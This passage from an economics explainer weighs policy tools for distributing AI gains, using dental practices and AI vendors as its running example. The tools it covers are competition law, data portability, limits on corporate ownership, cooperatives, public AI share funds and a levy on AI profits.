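A manager paid by percentage takes part of anything the dentist saves on the tool. The table also covers only the early years. Once every dentist in town has the cheaper tool, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to patients, as happened after the fee for eye lasers fell.

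Competition law can target the supplier's largest source of income, but it works slowly. The repair company that sued Intuitive in 2021 only won the right to continue its case in 2026. Eye surgeons got relief sooner from a new competitor. In Wossnig's model, competition among AI companies removes the rent and stops foreign owners from buying up capital, but it also leaves governments no rent to tax. A government therefore has to choose between cheaper AI and more tax revenue from it.

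**Data portability** reduces a vendor's power over its customers without requiring a lawsuit. For the three-doctor practice in the earlier example, halving the $60,000 cost of changing record systems would cut the extra its vendor can charge from $333 a month per doctor to $167. Medical record systems already have to let practices export their data, so extending the rule to dental software would be a modest step.

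Limits on corporate control, like the recent laws in Oregon and California, leave more of the gain with practitioners at first, but a manager can ask for a higher fixed fee at renewal. The limits may also reduce what retiring owners receive. If they drove away an investor offering $1.2 million for a practice and left a young dentist offering $960,000, the seller would lose $240,000 to the buyer. The limits do little about hospitals, which employ many more doctors than other companies do.

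**Cooperatives** change the dentist's share in the table only slightly, because a refund like DATEV's is a small part of the price. Their larger benefit is that members can refuse a price rise or a change in terms. They help only their members, so the dental assistant whose job the software replaces gets no refund.

**Public or wide ownership of AI shares** would bring money to people who have neither a practice nor a licence, as a tax on AI suppliers could. At present, a public fund with $1 trillion of AI shares that paid out 4% a year could give each American only about $118 a year. The payment would grow if AI companies came to earn as much as Trammell and Patel expect, so the fund would partly insure people against that future. But taxpayers would bear the losses if the shares fell.

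A tax on AI profits could raise money without the government buying anything. Bayraktar proposes a surcharge on large companies' unusually high profits from AI, with the government paying out the money to low-paid workers in the most exposed jobs. The surcharge would apply only while the gains failed to reach workers. However, it is difficult to measure which profits come from AI. Wossnig finds that a levy on revenue is harder to avoid than a tax on profit, but that a company can still escape part of it by booking sales in another country. If dentists had no other supplier, the company could also add the levy to their bills.
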